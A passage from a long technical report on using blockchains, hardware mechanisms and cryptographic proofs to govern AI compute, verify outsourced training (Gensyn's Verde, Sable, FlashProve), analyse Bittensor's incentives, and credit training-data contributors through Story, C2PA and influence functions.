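Shavit's proposal uses hashes throughout, but they stay on the chip or go to the central server rather than a blockchain. A blockchain might replace the server if two governments could not agree on who should run it. But a chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges its hash, so a slow public chain would delay that chip and might also delay the others in the run. A log that both governments witness would give them the same assurance with less delay.

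Shavit also suggests that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training histories, and any public log or blockchain could hold these hashes. Like EQTY Lab's manifests, they would not reveal a training run that a company did not disclose, so the scheme also needs the random snapshots and the registry.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI, drawing on published research and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table shows the ones most relevant here. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

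| Method | What it relies on | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors with access to data centres | Deployable now |
| Analysis of customs records | Existing trade data | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Serial numbers and reported transfers | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Signed replies and their timing | Near-term |
| Proof of what ran on a chip | Statements signed by the chip | Needs research |
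| Proof of training | Hashes, saved weights and a trusted cluster | Needs research |
| Off-switches in chips | Signed, expiring licences | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Signatures from several governments | Speculative |

The rating for signed statements may already be too low. It rests partly on a 2024 report that the protected mode of AI chips could not yet cover work spread over several chips, and chip makers have been working on that. It is harder to dispute Ansari's broader finding that governments could use the low-technology methods today, while a treaty between rivals would depend most on the least ready methods.

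Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, but that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. Shavit's scheme and several others depend on a computing facility that rival states both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The facility has to be secure enough that neither side can steal the other's models from it.

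In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research for the think tank RAND and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that, for now, a determined state could get around the technical ones. The other three need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

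None of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification is a blockchain, and in Ansari's list a blockchain appears only as a detail of Al Ramiah and colleagues' registry. The omission makes sense because a blockchain doesn't solve the hard part of verification, which is getting accurate data from a chip whose owner may want to falsify it. Rival states would still need a record that neither could alter, but each could keep a copy of signed inspection reports instead of using a blockchain.

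### Buterin's weekly signatures

Buterin's proposal would use a blockchain to help pause computation rather than to store evidence. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, on steering technology towards defence, he considers what to do if dangerous AI might be only about five years away. His first choice is legal liability for harm. If he became convinced this was not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

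Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices. The hardware would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures each week.

The same three signatures would work on every machine in the world because they would not name a particular device, so the bodies could not authorise one company's chips without authorising everyone's. Buterin cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Unlike a law ordering data centres to shut down, the signatures could not have exceptions added to them.

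Buterin adds that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain. Such a proof would let a device confirm publication without downloading the blockchain. He does not give a reason, but the rule is probably meant to prevent secret exemptions. Without it, the three bodies could announce a pause and secretly give that week's signatures to a favoured army. If publication were required, the army's machines would accept only public signatures, which everyone else could copy.

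This is a better use of a blockchain than most in this field, because the rule needs a guarantee that everyone can see the same record. In an ordinary witnessed log, the witnesses need not read the entries, so the operator could withhold the one with the signatures. A log could work if its witnesses had to publish every entry before they signed, provided that the army could not win over enough of them.

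However, the blockchain matters only in the unlikely event that all three bodies collude on a secret exemption or someone steals all three keys. All three must sign, so one honest body is otherwise enough to prevent a secret exemption. The blockchain doesn't address a much more likely problem, which is that one body refuses to sign for political reasons or loses its key, halting AI computing everywhere.

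Most of the difficulty is in the hardware. The owner has the machine and a strong motive to defeat the switch, so the trusted chip must resist physical attack and control something the machine cannot run without. It must also keep track of the date. In licensing schemes for single chips, the chip can send a fresh random number for the regulator to sign, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Buterin's signatures are the same for every device, so they cannot contain such a number, and an owner who could turn back the device's clock could reuse last month's signatures. O'Gara and colleagues list secure clocks and secure power supplies among the components such mechanisms may need.

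Engineers have designs for parts of the switch Buterin proposes. Ansari describes one by researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip. Each circuit disables an essential function when its licence expires. A RAND proposal would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. Nobody has shown that such a switch can withstand tampering by a government with a well-equipped laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear sites. Buterin also expects random inspections to back up his switch.

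Buterin's insistence on equal treatment does not suit governments that worry about smuggling. They want to switch off the stolen chips and leave the others running, which is impossible when signatures work on every device. Buterin accepts this limitation. He criticises export controls for assuming that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and he would rather limit everyone equally. Equal treatment may also be the proposal's best hope of acceptance. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any remote switch controlled by the few states that make them. A switch that also stopped the makers' own machines would be less threatening, though importing countries would still have to trust the three bodies.

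A pause can only cut computing power that has the switch, so Buterin's target of cutting at least 90% requires the switch in nearly all of the world's AI hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then four years to become sufficiently widespread. On that timeline, if chip makers had started when Buterin's essay appeared, the hardware would be common between mid-2030 and 2033, at or after the end of the five years he was worried about. Devices that attach to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

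Buterin calls the switch a stopgap. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and his proposal does not cover laptops.

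## Paying strangers to train models: Gensyn and Bittensor

Shavit's inspectors look for training runs that a chip owner wants to hide, whereas a buyer who hires strangers' computers worries that a provider will claim to have done training it skipped. A signature on the finished model would not show whether the provider ran the agreed 8,000 training steps or stopped after 2,000. The buyer could find out by repeating the training, but would then be doing the work the provider was hired to do.

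Two cryptocurrency projects have built markets to address this problem. Gensyn, a start-up, wants to check the calculation itself. Bittensor, a network that rewards AI work with its own token, has some participants score the work of others.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) set out Gensyn's method in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, and one belongs to the research arm of a16z crypto, the investment firm that led Gensyn's $43 million funding round in 2023.

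The buyer gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results match, the buyer accepts them. If the results differ, a referee works out who is wrong while doing very little of the computation. This is possible because the providers started from the same model, so there must be a first operation at which their calculations parted. For a job of 8,000 training steps, the search could go like this:

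1. During the run, each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all, and hashes each one. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the working data of the training algorithm.
2. Both providers send their 20 hashes to the referee, who finds the first pair that differs. The dispute must lie in the 400 steps before it.
3. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every twentieth one. They then rerun the disputed 20 steps and send a hash for each, which identifies the first disputed step.
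4. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications. Each provider sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
5. Both providers reveal their records of that operation, and the referee decides between them.

The providers have rerun 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 checkpoints would cut the rerun to about 1% but would need a few terabytes. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built over the operations in the step before it, so a provider cannot change its account of the computation between the search for the step and the search for the operation.

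The referee can often decide without repeating the operation. If the two records name different operations, the referee looks up which one the buyer's model requires. If they show different inputs, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the agreed checkpoint, or looks at the output of the earlier operation that produced it. The referee repeats the operation only if the providers agree on the inputs and disagree on the output. Repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

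One honest provider is enough to guarantee the right result, however many others cheat, whereas a majority vote would fail if most providers cheated. If every provider is dishonest, the method accepts a wrong model. When they all submit the same wrong model, no dispute is triggered. When they submit different ones, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the one that remains.

### Why different chips must agree exactly

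The referee compares hashes, so two honest providers must produce identical results or Verde will judge one of them to be cheating. Ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee identical results because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With numbers rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips with different numbers of cores split up long sums differently, so their results can differ. Shavit's inspectors could accept weights that were close, but Verde's referee can't, because hashes don't show how close two results are.

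Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every chip add in the same order. It still spreads a matrix multiplication over many cores, but each entry of the result is a long sum that one core adds up in a fixed sequence. This leaves some of the chip's capacity idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer jobs took than with ordinary software:

| Model and hardware | Running the model | Training or fine-tuning |
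|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 (a small, older chip) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, A100 with more memory | 98% | 126% |

The buyer also pays at least two providers, so training the 1-billion-weight model on A100s would take about 3.3 times the computing of an ordinary run (2 × 1.67), and fine-tuning the larger one about 4.5 times, not counting any disputes. The real gap is probably wider, because developers commonly train in lower precision to save memory and time. RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers, and Arun and colleagues compared it with ordinary software using the same format.

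The largest limitation is that RepOps guaranteed matching results only for jobs that fit on one GPU. Large models train on thousands of GPUs at once, which have to add up one another's results, and the order of addition can again change the total. Arun and colleagues expected the same technique to solve this but left it to future work.

### Proving a calculation with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof makes a second provider unnecessary. The provider attaches a proof that the calculation was correct, and anyone can check it with far less work than the calculation took. Strictly, a "zero-knowledge" proof also reveals nothing else, such as the model's weights, but Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrency developers often use the name for any short proof, including ones that hide nothing.

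These proofs are possible because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Suppose a provider says that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The buyer can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³, about 1,400 times as many when n is 4,096. A wrong C almost never passes, as long as the provider could not predict r. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks of this kind to link every layer of the model to the next.

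Until recently, proving a model's output took prohibitively long. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a faster statistical check, cites one system that took 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a 7-billion-weight model. It also cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. It repeats an estimate, based on the zkLLM figures, that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove and another 23 days for commitments. The 23-day figure is misleading because zkLLM commits to a model only once.

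Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of work by a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices, while running the model costs about a tenth of a cent. Per weight and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Anthropic's FlashProve handles the largest model so far, a version of Llama 4 that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and batches of 24 prompts reduce the time to about 9 seconds per prompt.

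Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices the model made, but it can leak the weights, so it suits models that are already public. FlashProve's proof hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token. Both proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. On ordinary text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

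| Method | Computing needed, compared with one ordinary run | Largest model measured | What the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | About 3 to 4.5 times for Llama models on A100s | 8 billion weights | At least one provider |
| Sable (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times | 32 billion weights | The cryptography |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 70 to 95 times | About 400 billion weights | The cryptography |

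Verde covers training, while the other two systems in the table only prove that a finished model gave a certain answer. Training is much harder to prove because each step also works backwards through the model and updates its weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network, and call the approach impractical for language models.

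One proposal is to prove the result of the training instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-weight model, though the prototype did not measure every part of the calculation. A buyer who receives the weights can run such a test without a proof. But a good score would not show that the provider used the buyer's data or left out a backdoor. Verde, by contrast, in effect checks every step, because any departure from the agreed training changes the final hash.

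### Escrow, deposits and the referee

Verde does not require a blockchain, since the buyer can act as referee. But a buyer who decides disputes has a reason to rule against a provider and keep the money. A smart contract could remove that temptation by holding the payment and both providers' deposits, comparing the hashes, and paying out by fixed rules. Wüst and Gervais's chart also points to a public blockchain here, because the participants are strangers with no third party they all trust.

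The deposit replaces the reputation that an anonymous provider lacks. Suppose a job pays P, costs the provider c to do honestly, and has a probability q of being checked against a second provider. An honest provider earns P − c. A cheat who does no work earns P if the job isn't checked and loses a deposit D if it is. Honesty pays better when q(P + D) is greater than c. For a job that pays $100 and costs $80, with one job in twenty checked, the deposit must exceed $1,500. The buyer saves a lot of computing by hiring a second provider for only 5% of jobs, but providers must tie up more than 15 times the price of each job.

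Deposits do not stop one owner from posing as many providers, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the contract picks two providers at random, an owner who controls a share s of the network controls both with probability s² and can make their false results match. That probability is 1% for an owner with 10% of the network and 9% for one with 30%.

Arun and colleagues had not built the smart contract. Ethereum's programming environment doesn't natively support the decimal arithmetic that AI models use, so even repeating one operation there is awkward. Cryptographic proofs would also be awkward because of their size, which is about 135 megabytes for Sable's and about 19 for FlashProve's.

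An ordinary cloud contract covers the same risks. The customer rents a machine from a known company and runs the training itself, so it has no one else's result to check. The company may still be dishonest, but it has assets and other customers, and it can be sued. It typically gives credits for outages, and a bank or escrow agent can hold a large payment until delivery. A customer who distrusts the company can ask for hardware attestation.

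A market of strangers is useful mainly to people excluded from ordinary cloud contracts, such as the owner of a few spare GPUs whom no large customer would sign with, or a buyer whom the cloud companies refuse. Under Verde, every provider receives the training data and the referee also has access to it, so a hospital could not use Verde with patients' records.

### What Gensyn has launched

Gensyn's live network does not yet offer the service that Verde was designed for. According to *Gensyn's Vision*, a project page on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the main network opened on April 22, 2026 with an application called Delphi, and the token went on sale on exchanges a week later. The page lists "auditable training" among the products Gensyn plans to build from the third quarter of 2026 onward.

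Gensyn's Delphi is a site where people trade on the answers to questions and an AI model settles the outcome. Gensyn charges 0.5% of the trading volume, uses it to buy its own token, and destroys some of what it buys, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. This creates demand for the token even if nobody pays to train a model.

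The evidence of training on Gensyn comes from its test network, and the reported totals differ. When Gensyn began selling its token in December 2025, it advertised more than 2 million trained models and 165,000 users. Binance's page gives about 230,000 trainings. The two totals may count different things, and neither shows how large the models were or whether anybody paid for them.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper jobs

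Supporters often argue that idle GPUs around the world should cost less than a cloud company's. Allen and colleagues found that the industry had mostly shown that decentralised training of large models is possible, but had not directly compared its cost with that of centralised services. They call it a misconception that cheaper GPUs mean cheaper jobs.

*DICOMPUTE* (2026) gives a formula for a fairer comparison. It adds up the costs of equipment, energy, data transfer, staff, security, failed jobs and payments to providers, then divides the total by the number of successful jobs. The hourly price of a GPU covers only some of these costs.

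Verification alone can make strangers' GPUs more expensive than the cloud. Suppose a cloud company charges $2.50 for an hour on a GPU and a stranger charges $1. If two strangers run every job with RepOps, at the 67% overhead measured for Llama training, each hour of useful work costs $3.34. The strangers would have to charge less than 75 cents an hour to beat the cloud. With spot checks on one job in twenty, the cost falls to $1.75, which is cheaper than the cloud if few jobs fail and moving the data costs little. Nobody has published such a comparison for a real market, so the claim that decentralised computing is cheaper is untested, though plausible for small jobs.

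### How Bittensor scores work

Bittensor pays for results without checking the calculation behind them. Like Bitcoin, it limits its token, TAO, to 21 million, and it issues new TAO with every block. The network consists of subnets, each of them a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing files. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how a subnet shares out its tokens:

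1. The subnet's creator writes the rules for the task and for judging it.
2. Participants called miners do the work.
3. Validators, who must lock up TAO as a stake, test the miners and give them scores. Other holders can add their TAO to a validator's stake and share its earnings.
4. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores. Miners receive 41% of the new tokens, validators 41%, and the creator 18%.

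The formula that combines the scores weights them by stake and lowers any score above the weighted median to that median. Suppose a validator with 40% of the stake gives its friend's miner 0.9, and two others with 60% between them give it 0.3. The median is 0.3, so the formula cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. If the friendly validator held 60%, the median would be 0.9 and the inflated score would stand.

The blockchain shows that nobody altered the scores after the validators submitted them, but it can't show that the scores are accurate, because the judging happens off the chain. This is the oracle problem. Validators also earn more when they agree with the majority, so a validator can profit by copying others' scores without testing anyone, a practice known as weight copying.

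### Who controls the scores

Lui and Sun analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 Bittensor subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, which is enough to set the scores.

They also found that miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance (0.1 to 0.3). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the performance measure was itself a score from the validators, so a subnet whose validators judged badly could still show a strong link between measured performance and reward. Validators' rewards tracked their stake even more closely, as the formula intends.

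Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor, though anyone can check the public records they used. Wallets are an imperfect stand-in for people because one person can own many. This weakens their proposed remedy, a limit on how much stake counts for each wallet, since a large holder could split its stake among several. Their data ends the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets, so concentration may be different now.

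### Rewards that follow investors

Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much TAO each subnet received. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) describes the two rules used since then. At first, each subnet got its own token, and for nine months the subnets with the highest token prices received the most TAO. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on investors' net deposits of TAO, averaged so that the effect of a deposit halves every 30 days. Under both rules, a subnet that attracts money earns more tokens, which helps it attract more money. Customers affect a subnet's share only if investors take them into account.

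Subnets have adapted to the rule. *State of Bittensor*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, reports that some of the largest, including Chutes and Lium, spend most or all of their revenue buying back their own tokens, which counts as money coming in. Miners tend to sell the tokens they earn, which counts as money going out, so a subnet can also gain by paying its miners less. On April 16, 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners, and only 20 were destroying none. A subnet with no useful work to buy has a good reason to destroy miners' tokens, but it still receives new TAO.

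### Revenue from outside customers

Bittensor halved the number of new tokens it issues in December 2025, to about 3,600 TAO a day. The independent analysis *Bittensor and TAO* puts the value of these tokens at about $323 million a year, at a price of $246 each, and revenue from outside customers at $3 million to $15 million. On those figures, customer revenue is at most 5% of the value of the new tokens.

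Supporters cite higher revenue figures. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR* reports that three subnets renting out computing power (Targon, Chutes and Lium) were earning at a combined rate of $20 million a year about three months after they began charging. DefiLlama's *TAO* attributes a much larger figure to the research firm Canonical Labs, $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. But it also cites the firm's estimate that the subnets running AI models receive $22 to $40 in tokens for every dollar they earn. At that ratio, the whole network's revenue would be about $8 million to $15 million a year, so the $43 million probably includes something other than payments from outside customers.

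The best argument for the subsidy is that a market needs suppliers before it can attract customers. Bitcoin also paid its miners in new coins long before fees amounted to much. Bittensor has gathered GPUs from strangers without owning a data centre, and three subnets found paying customers soon after they started to charge. The subsidy also shrinks over time, because the number of new tokens issued halves roughly every four years. Its success depends largely on whether customers stay when prices have to cover the miners' costs. The published revenue figures can't show this while new tokens cover most of those costs.

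### Decentralised governance of AI development

Some supporters want token holders to govern AI development as well as contribute to it. The usual form is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members vote on proposals and smart contracts carry out the results. A DAO could, for example, choose which model to fund or what rules it should follow. The appeal is that no single company would decide how a widely used model behaves.

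Allen and colleagues report that mainstream AI developers have not adopted decentralised governance to any real extent. Developers have an obvious reason to refuse, since it would give strangers control over their main product. A smart contract can enforce only decisions it can carry out itself, such as releasing money. If members vote to change a model's behaviour, whoever holds the weights still has to make the change.

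Weighting votes by tokens might also not spread power widely. Throughout the period covered by Lui and Sun's data, Bittensor let its 64 largest validators divide the new tokens, and a wealthy company could gain influence over a DAO by buying tokens on the open market. Giving each person one vote would prevent that, but the DAO would then need a way to tell people apart, which anonymous wallets do not provide.

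## Crediting and paying for training data: Story and OpenLedger

Gensyn and Bittensor pay people for computing power or for the results it produces. Other cryptocurrency projects want to pay the people whose writing, pictures and recordings are used to train a model. Suppose a nurse publishes an online guide to dressing wounds, and a medical model later gives patients good advice on the subject. To pay her a fair share of the model's income, somebody has to know that she made the guide, that the developer trained the model on it, and how much it improved the model's answers.

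These facts need different kinds of evidence. A registry can help show who made the guide, but usually only the developer knows what the model was trained on. A statistician has to estimate the guide's effect on the answers, because nobody can look it up. Story, a blockchain for intellectual property, began with authorship and licences. OpenLedger, a blockchain for AI models, is meant to measure influence.

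### Registering a work on Story

Story opened its main network in February 2025. The nurse would register her guide in roughly these steps:

1. She creates a token that stands for the guide and belongs to her wallet. Its entry holds a hash of the guide and a description.
2. She attaches a licence. Story supplies a standard legal contract with options, such as whether others may sell adaptations and what share of the revenue they owe her. The chain stores her choices in a form that programs can read.
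3. A developer who wants to use the guide pays a smart contract, which issues a licence token as a receipt.
4. Anyone who registers an adaptation links it to the original. When the adaptation earns money through Story's contracts, they pay out the agreed shares.

Say the nurse asks for 10% of the revenue from all later versions, a translator asks for 5%, and an app built on the translation takes in $100. The contract sends $10 to the nurse and $5 to the translator and leaves $85 for the app's maker. Nobody has to keep accounts or chase payments. But the contract can divide only the money that passes through it, so a company that copies the translation and sells it for ordinary dollars pays nothing to the nurse or the translator.

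Story's developers also intended it for AI agents. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes that these agents license work and sell training data to one another through contracts on Story, with no person involved.

In June 2026 Story renamed itself the DATA Foundation, made Muttoni its chief executive and turned to AI training data. Its new registry, Trace, takes entries from other applications, chiefly Kled, a marketplace where people sell their own data. The company's October press release, *DATA Network joins Sui and Walrus to scale the supply chain* (Brave New Coin, 2026), says that Trace records each contribution's origin and the rights attached to it, and settles payment to the contributor. One of its examples of valuable data is a nurse describing a patient's night in her own words. Trace could show that the nurse agreed to sell that recording, but not that the patient agreed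 or that the hospital allowed it, both of which would matter to a buyer's lawyers.

### Content credentials and copyright registers

Photographers can already document how a picture was made and edited without a blockchain. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for content credentials. A camera or editing program writes a short record of how it made the file, adds a hash of the picture, signs the record and stores it in the file. A program that later edits the picture adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. Anyone with the file can check the signatures offline.

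Many websites strip the credentials from uploaded pictures. To get around this, Numbers Protocol, a company with its own blockchain for photographs and video, registers media on a public ledger. Allen and colleagues note that this record persists even after the credentials are stripped. A person who finds the bare picture can, in principle, hash it and look up the hash on the ledger.

The lookup often fails because a website that strips the credentials usually also compresses the picture, which changes the file's hash. Finding the record then requires a watermark or a perceptual fingerprint, a code computed from how the picture looks that stays nearly the same when the file is compressed. C2PA's standard allows both, and an ordinary online database can hold the fingerprints.

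The nurse owns the copyright in her guide from the moment she writes it, but in the United States, the owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing. Courts presume that a registration made within five years of publication is valid, and anyone who knowingly lies on the form can be fined up to $2,500. An entry on Story can also serve as evidence in an American court, but it carries no such presumption, and someone who lies in an entry risks only a deposit, and only if somebody disputes the entry.

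### Altered copies and false first claims

If a thief crops one of the nurse's photographs or rewords a sentence of her guide, the copy gets a new hash and can enter a registry as a new work. Registries can check for near-copies instead of exact matches. *Semantics and Non-Fungible Tokens for Copyright Management on the Metaverse and Beyond* (2022) describes a blockchain design that stores a signature of each image and blocks later images that resemble it too closely. The design has no way to handle an original submitted after its copy.

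That case is likely to be common, because most works have been online for years without anyone registering them. If a thief registers the nurse's guide on Monday and she registers it on Wednesday, both timestamps are accurate, but the thief's claim looks stronger. If the registry blocks near-copies, she can't register her own guide at all. Blocking also stops people who may lawfully reuse part of a work, such as a reviewer who quotes it.

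A nurse who writes a wound-care guide can protect herself by registering it on Story before she publishes it, since nobody else could then have an earlier entry. A timestamp from any trusted authority would work just as well. For works published before they were registered, somebody has to weigh the evidence of who wrote them. Story lets people challenge an entry by putting up a deposit, and it sends contested cases to an outside panel of token holders, who vote on authorship with less evidence than a court would have and no power to call witnesses.

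Datasets are harder to match than songs or photographs. Allen and colleagues note that a seller can break a dataset into parts, mix some of them with parts of other datasets and change many entries while keeping most of its value. Whether two datasets are effectively the same is then a matter of judgement that comparing hashes will not settle.

In their chapter on misconceptions, Allen and colleagues reject another claim by supporters, that registering content on a blockchain will show whether a person or an AI made it. They cite the oracle problem, since the label has to come from a detection program or from whoever made the file. Registration does work when the maker wants to declare the content's origin. Everlyn, a company that generates video with AI, anchors a hash of every video its model makes, and anyone with an unaltered copy can confirm that it is AI-generated. But somebody who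 wants to pass off AI text as their own can retype it into a program that signs what people type. Catching that would take a registry covering nearly everything people make, on devices nobody can fool, and Allen and colleagues think such a registry is improbable in the foreseeable future.

### Whether a developer trained on the work

Even with a perfect record of authorship, the nurse can't learn from the ledger what developers did with her guide. The ledger holds only what somebody chooses to enter, so it can miss use of the guide just as it can miss chips that an owner hides. A licence token shows that a developer paid, but the developer may never have used the guide. The absence of a token is no evidence either way, because a developer who scraped the guide without permission had no reason to record it.

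Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private data or used their customers' data or AI-generated text. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

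If the nurse put her guide on her own small website, the site is probably among the 90% of domains that never appear in the summaries. If she put it on a large platform, she would find the platform's name but not learn whether the developer took her page. The summaries are more useful to a big publisher, which can see its own domain and open negotiations. The DATA Foundation claimed in an October press release that the AI Act and lawsuits over training data have made provenance "a procurement requirement for labs". The Act's summary does not require proof of origin for each item, so any such pressure comes mainly from the lawsuits.

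Outsiders can sometimes find out what a model was trained on by testing it. Allen and colleagues cite many papers on extracting training data and on testing whether a given text was in the training set. Researchers study these methods as privacy attacks, but an author can use them as evidence. If a model reproduces two pages of the guide word for word, it was almost certainly trained on the text, though perhaps on a copy from another site. If it gives the same advice in other words, it may have learned it from one of many textbooks.

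A court can go further and order a developer to hand over its files. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case was about the downloading; the judge had ruled that training itself was fair use. The plaintiffs' lawyers got the lists of books through the lawsuit. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. It paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, without trying to measure how much each book had contributed to Anthropic's models.

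### How influence functions work

A flat price is crude. The guide might have taught the model most of what it knows about wounds, or it might have repeated what a thousand other pages already said. The usual tool for estimating the difference is the influence function, which the computer scientists Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine learning in 2017. It estimates how the model's error on one question would change if one training example counted slightly more:

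I(z, t) = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example and t is the question. The gradient g(z) lists, for each weight, how the error on z would change if that weight rose a little, and g(t) is the same list for the question. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the average error, so one example can hardly shift them, and the formula therefore divides by H. The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and the products added up. A negative result means the example helped. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates the effect of removing the example from a training set of n examples.

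For example, a model might have a single weight, which is the number of days it predicts every patient will stay in hospital. If it is trained on 100 records that average 5 days, its weight is 5. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true stay, so H is 1. If a new patient stays 7 days, the error is 2 and g(t) is 5 − 7 = −2.

One record is a 15-day stay, with a gradient of 5 − 15 = −10. Its influence is −(−2)(−10) = −20, so removing it should raise the error by 20/100, from 2.00 to 2.20. Retraining on the other 99 records gives a weight of 4.90 and an error of 2.21, so the estimate is close. Another record is a 1-day stay, with a gradient of 4 and an influence of +8. Removing it should cut the error to 1.92, and retraining gives the same figure.

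The long-stay record helped with this patient and the short-stay record did harm, but the reverse is true for a patient who goes home after 3 days. A scheme that pays by influence therefore has to recompute the scores for every answer or use a fixed set of questions, and the choice of questions determines who gets paid. With a chatbot, nobody has the correct answer to compare against, so the methods usually measure how far each example pushed the model toward the answer it gave. As a result, a contributor whose bad data produced a wrong answer can earn as much as one whose good data produced a right one.

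Duplicate data is also a problem. If two people contribute the same fact, removing either copy changes nothing, so both get a score near zero even though the model needed one of them. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, fixes this by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the data could have arrived. If the fact is worth $10, each person gets $5. But if one of them posts a second copy under another name, the $10 is split three ways and that person collects $6.67. Data Shapley therefore makes it profitable to post copies under false names, which is called a Sybil attack.

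Language models also make the Hessian very large. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or 64 quintillion for a model with 8 billion weights, so all the practical methods use shortcuts. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) compress the gradients before comparing them. In a test on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and a dataset of a billion tokens, their method processed data up to 6,500 times faster than earlier methods of similar accuracy. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as in the test dataset.

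### How OpenLedger assigns credit

OpenLedger pools data on specialised subjects into "datanets". Its *Proof of Attribution* describes a cryptographic mechanism that links contributions to a model's outputs and rewards people according to how significant their data was for each answer. The cryptography protects the list of contributions, but each contribution's significance is a statistical estimate.

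According to Binance's page on the project, OpenLedger estimates the influence of training data on a model's answer in two ways. For small models it uses gradients, as influence functions do. For large ones it uses suffix arrays to find exact matches between the answer and the training text. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so a computer can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the list. In a text of a trillion words that takes about 40 steps, which is fast enough to do for every answer.

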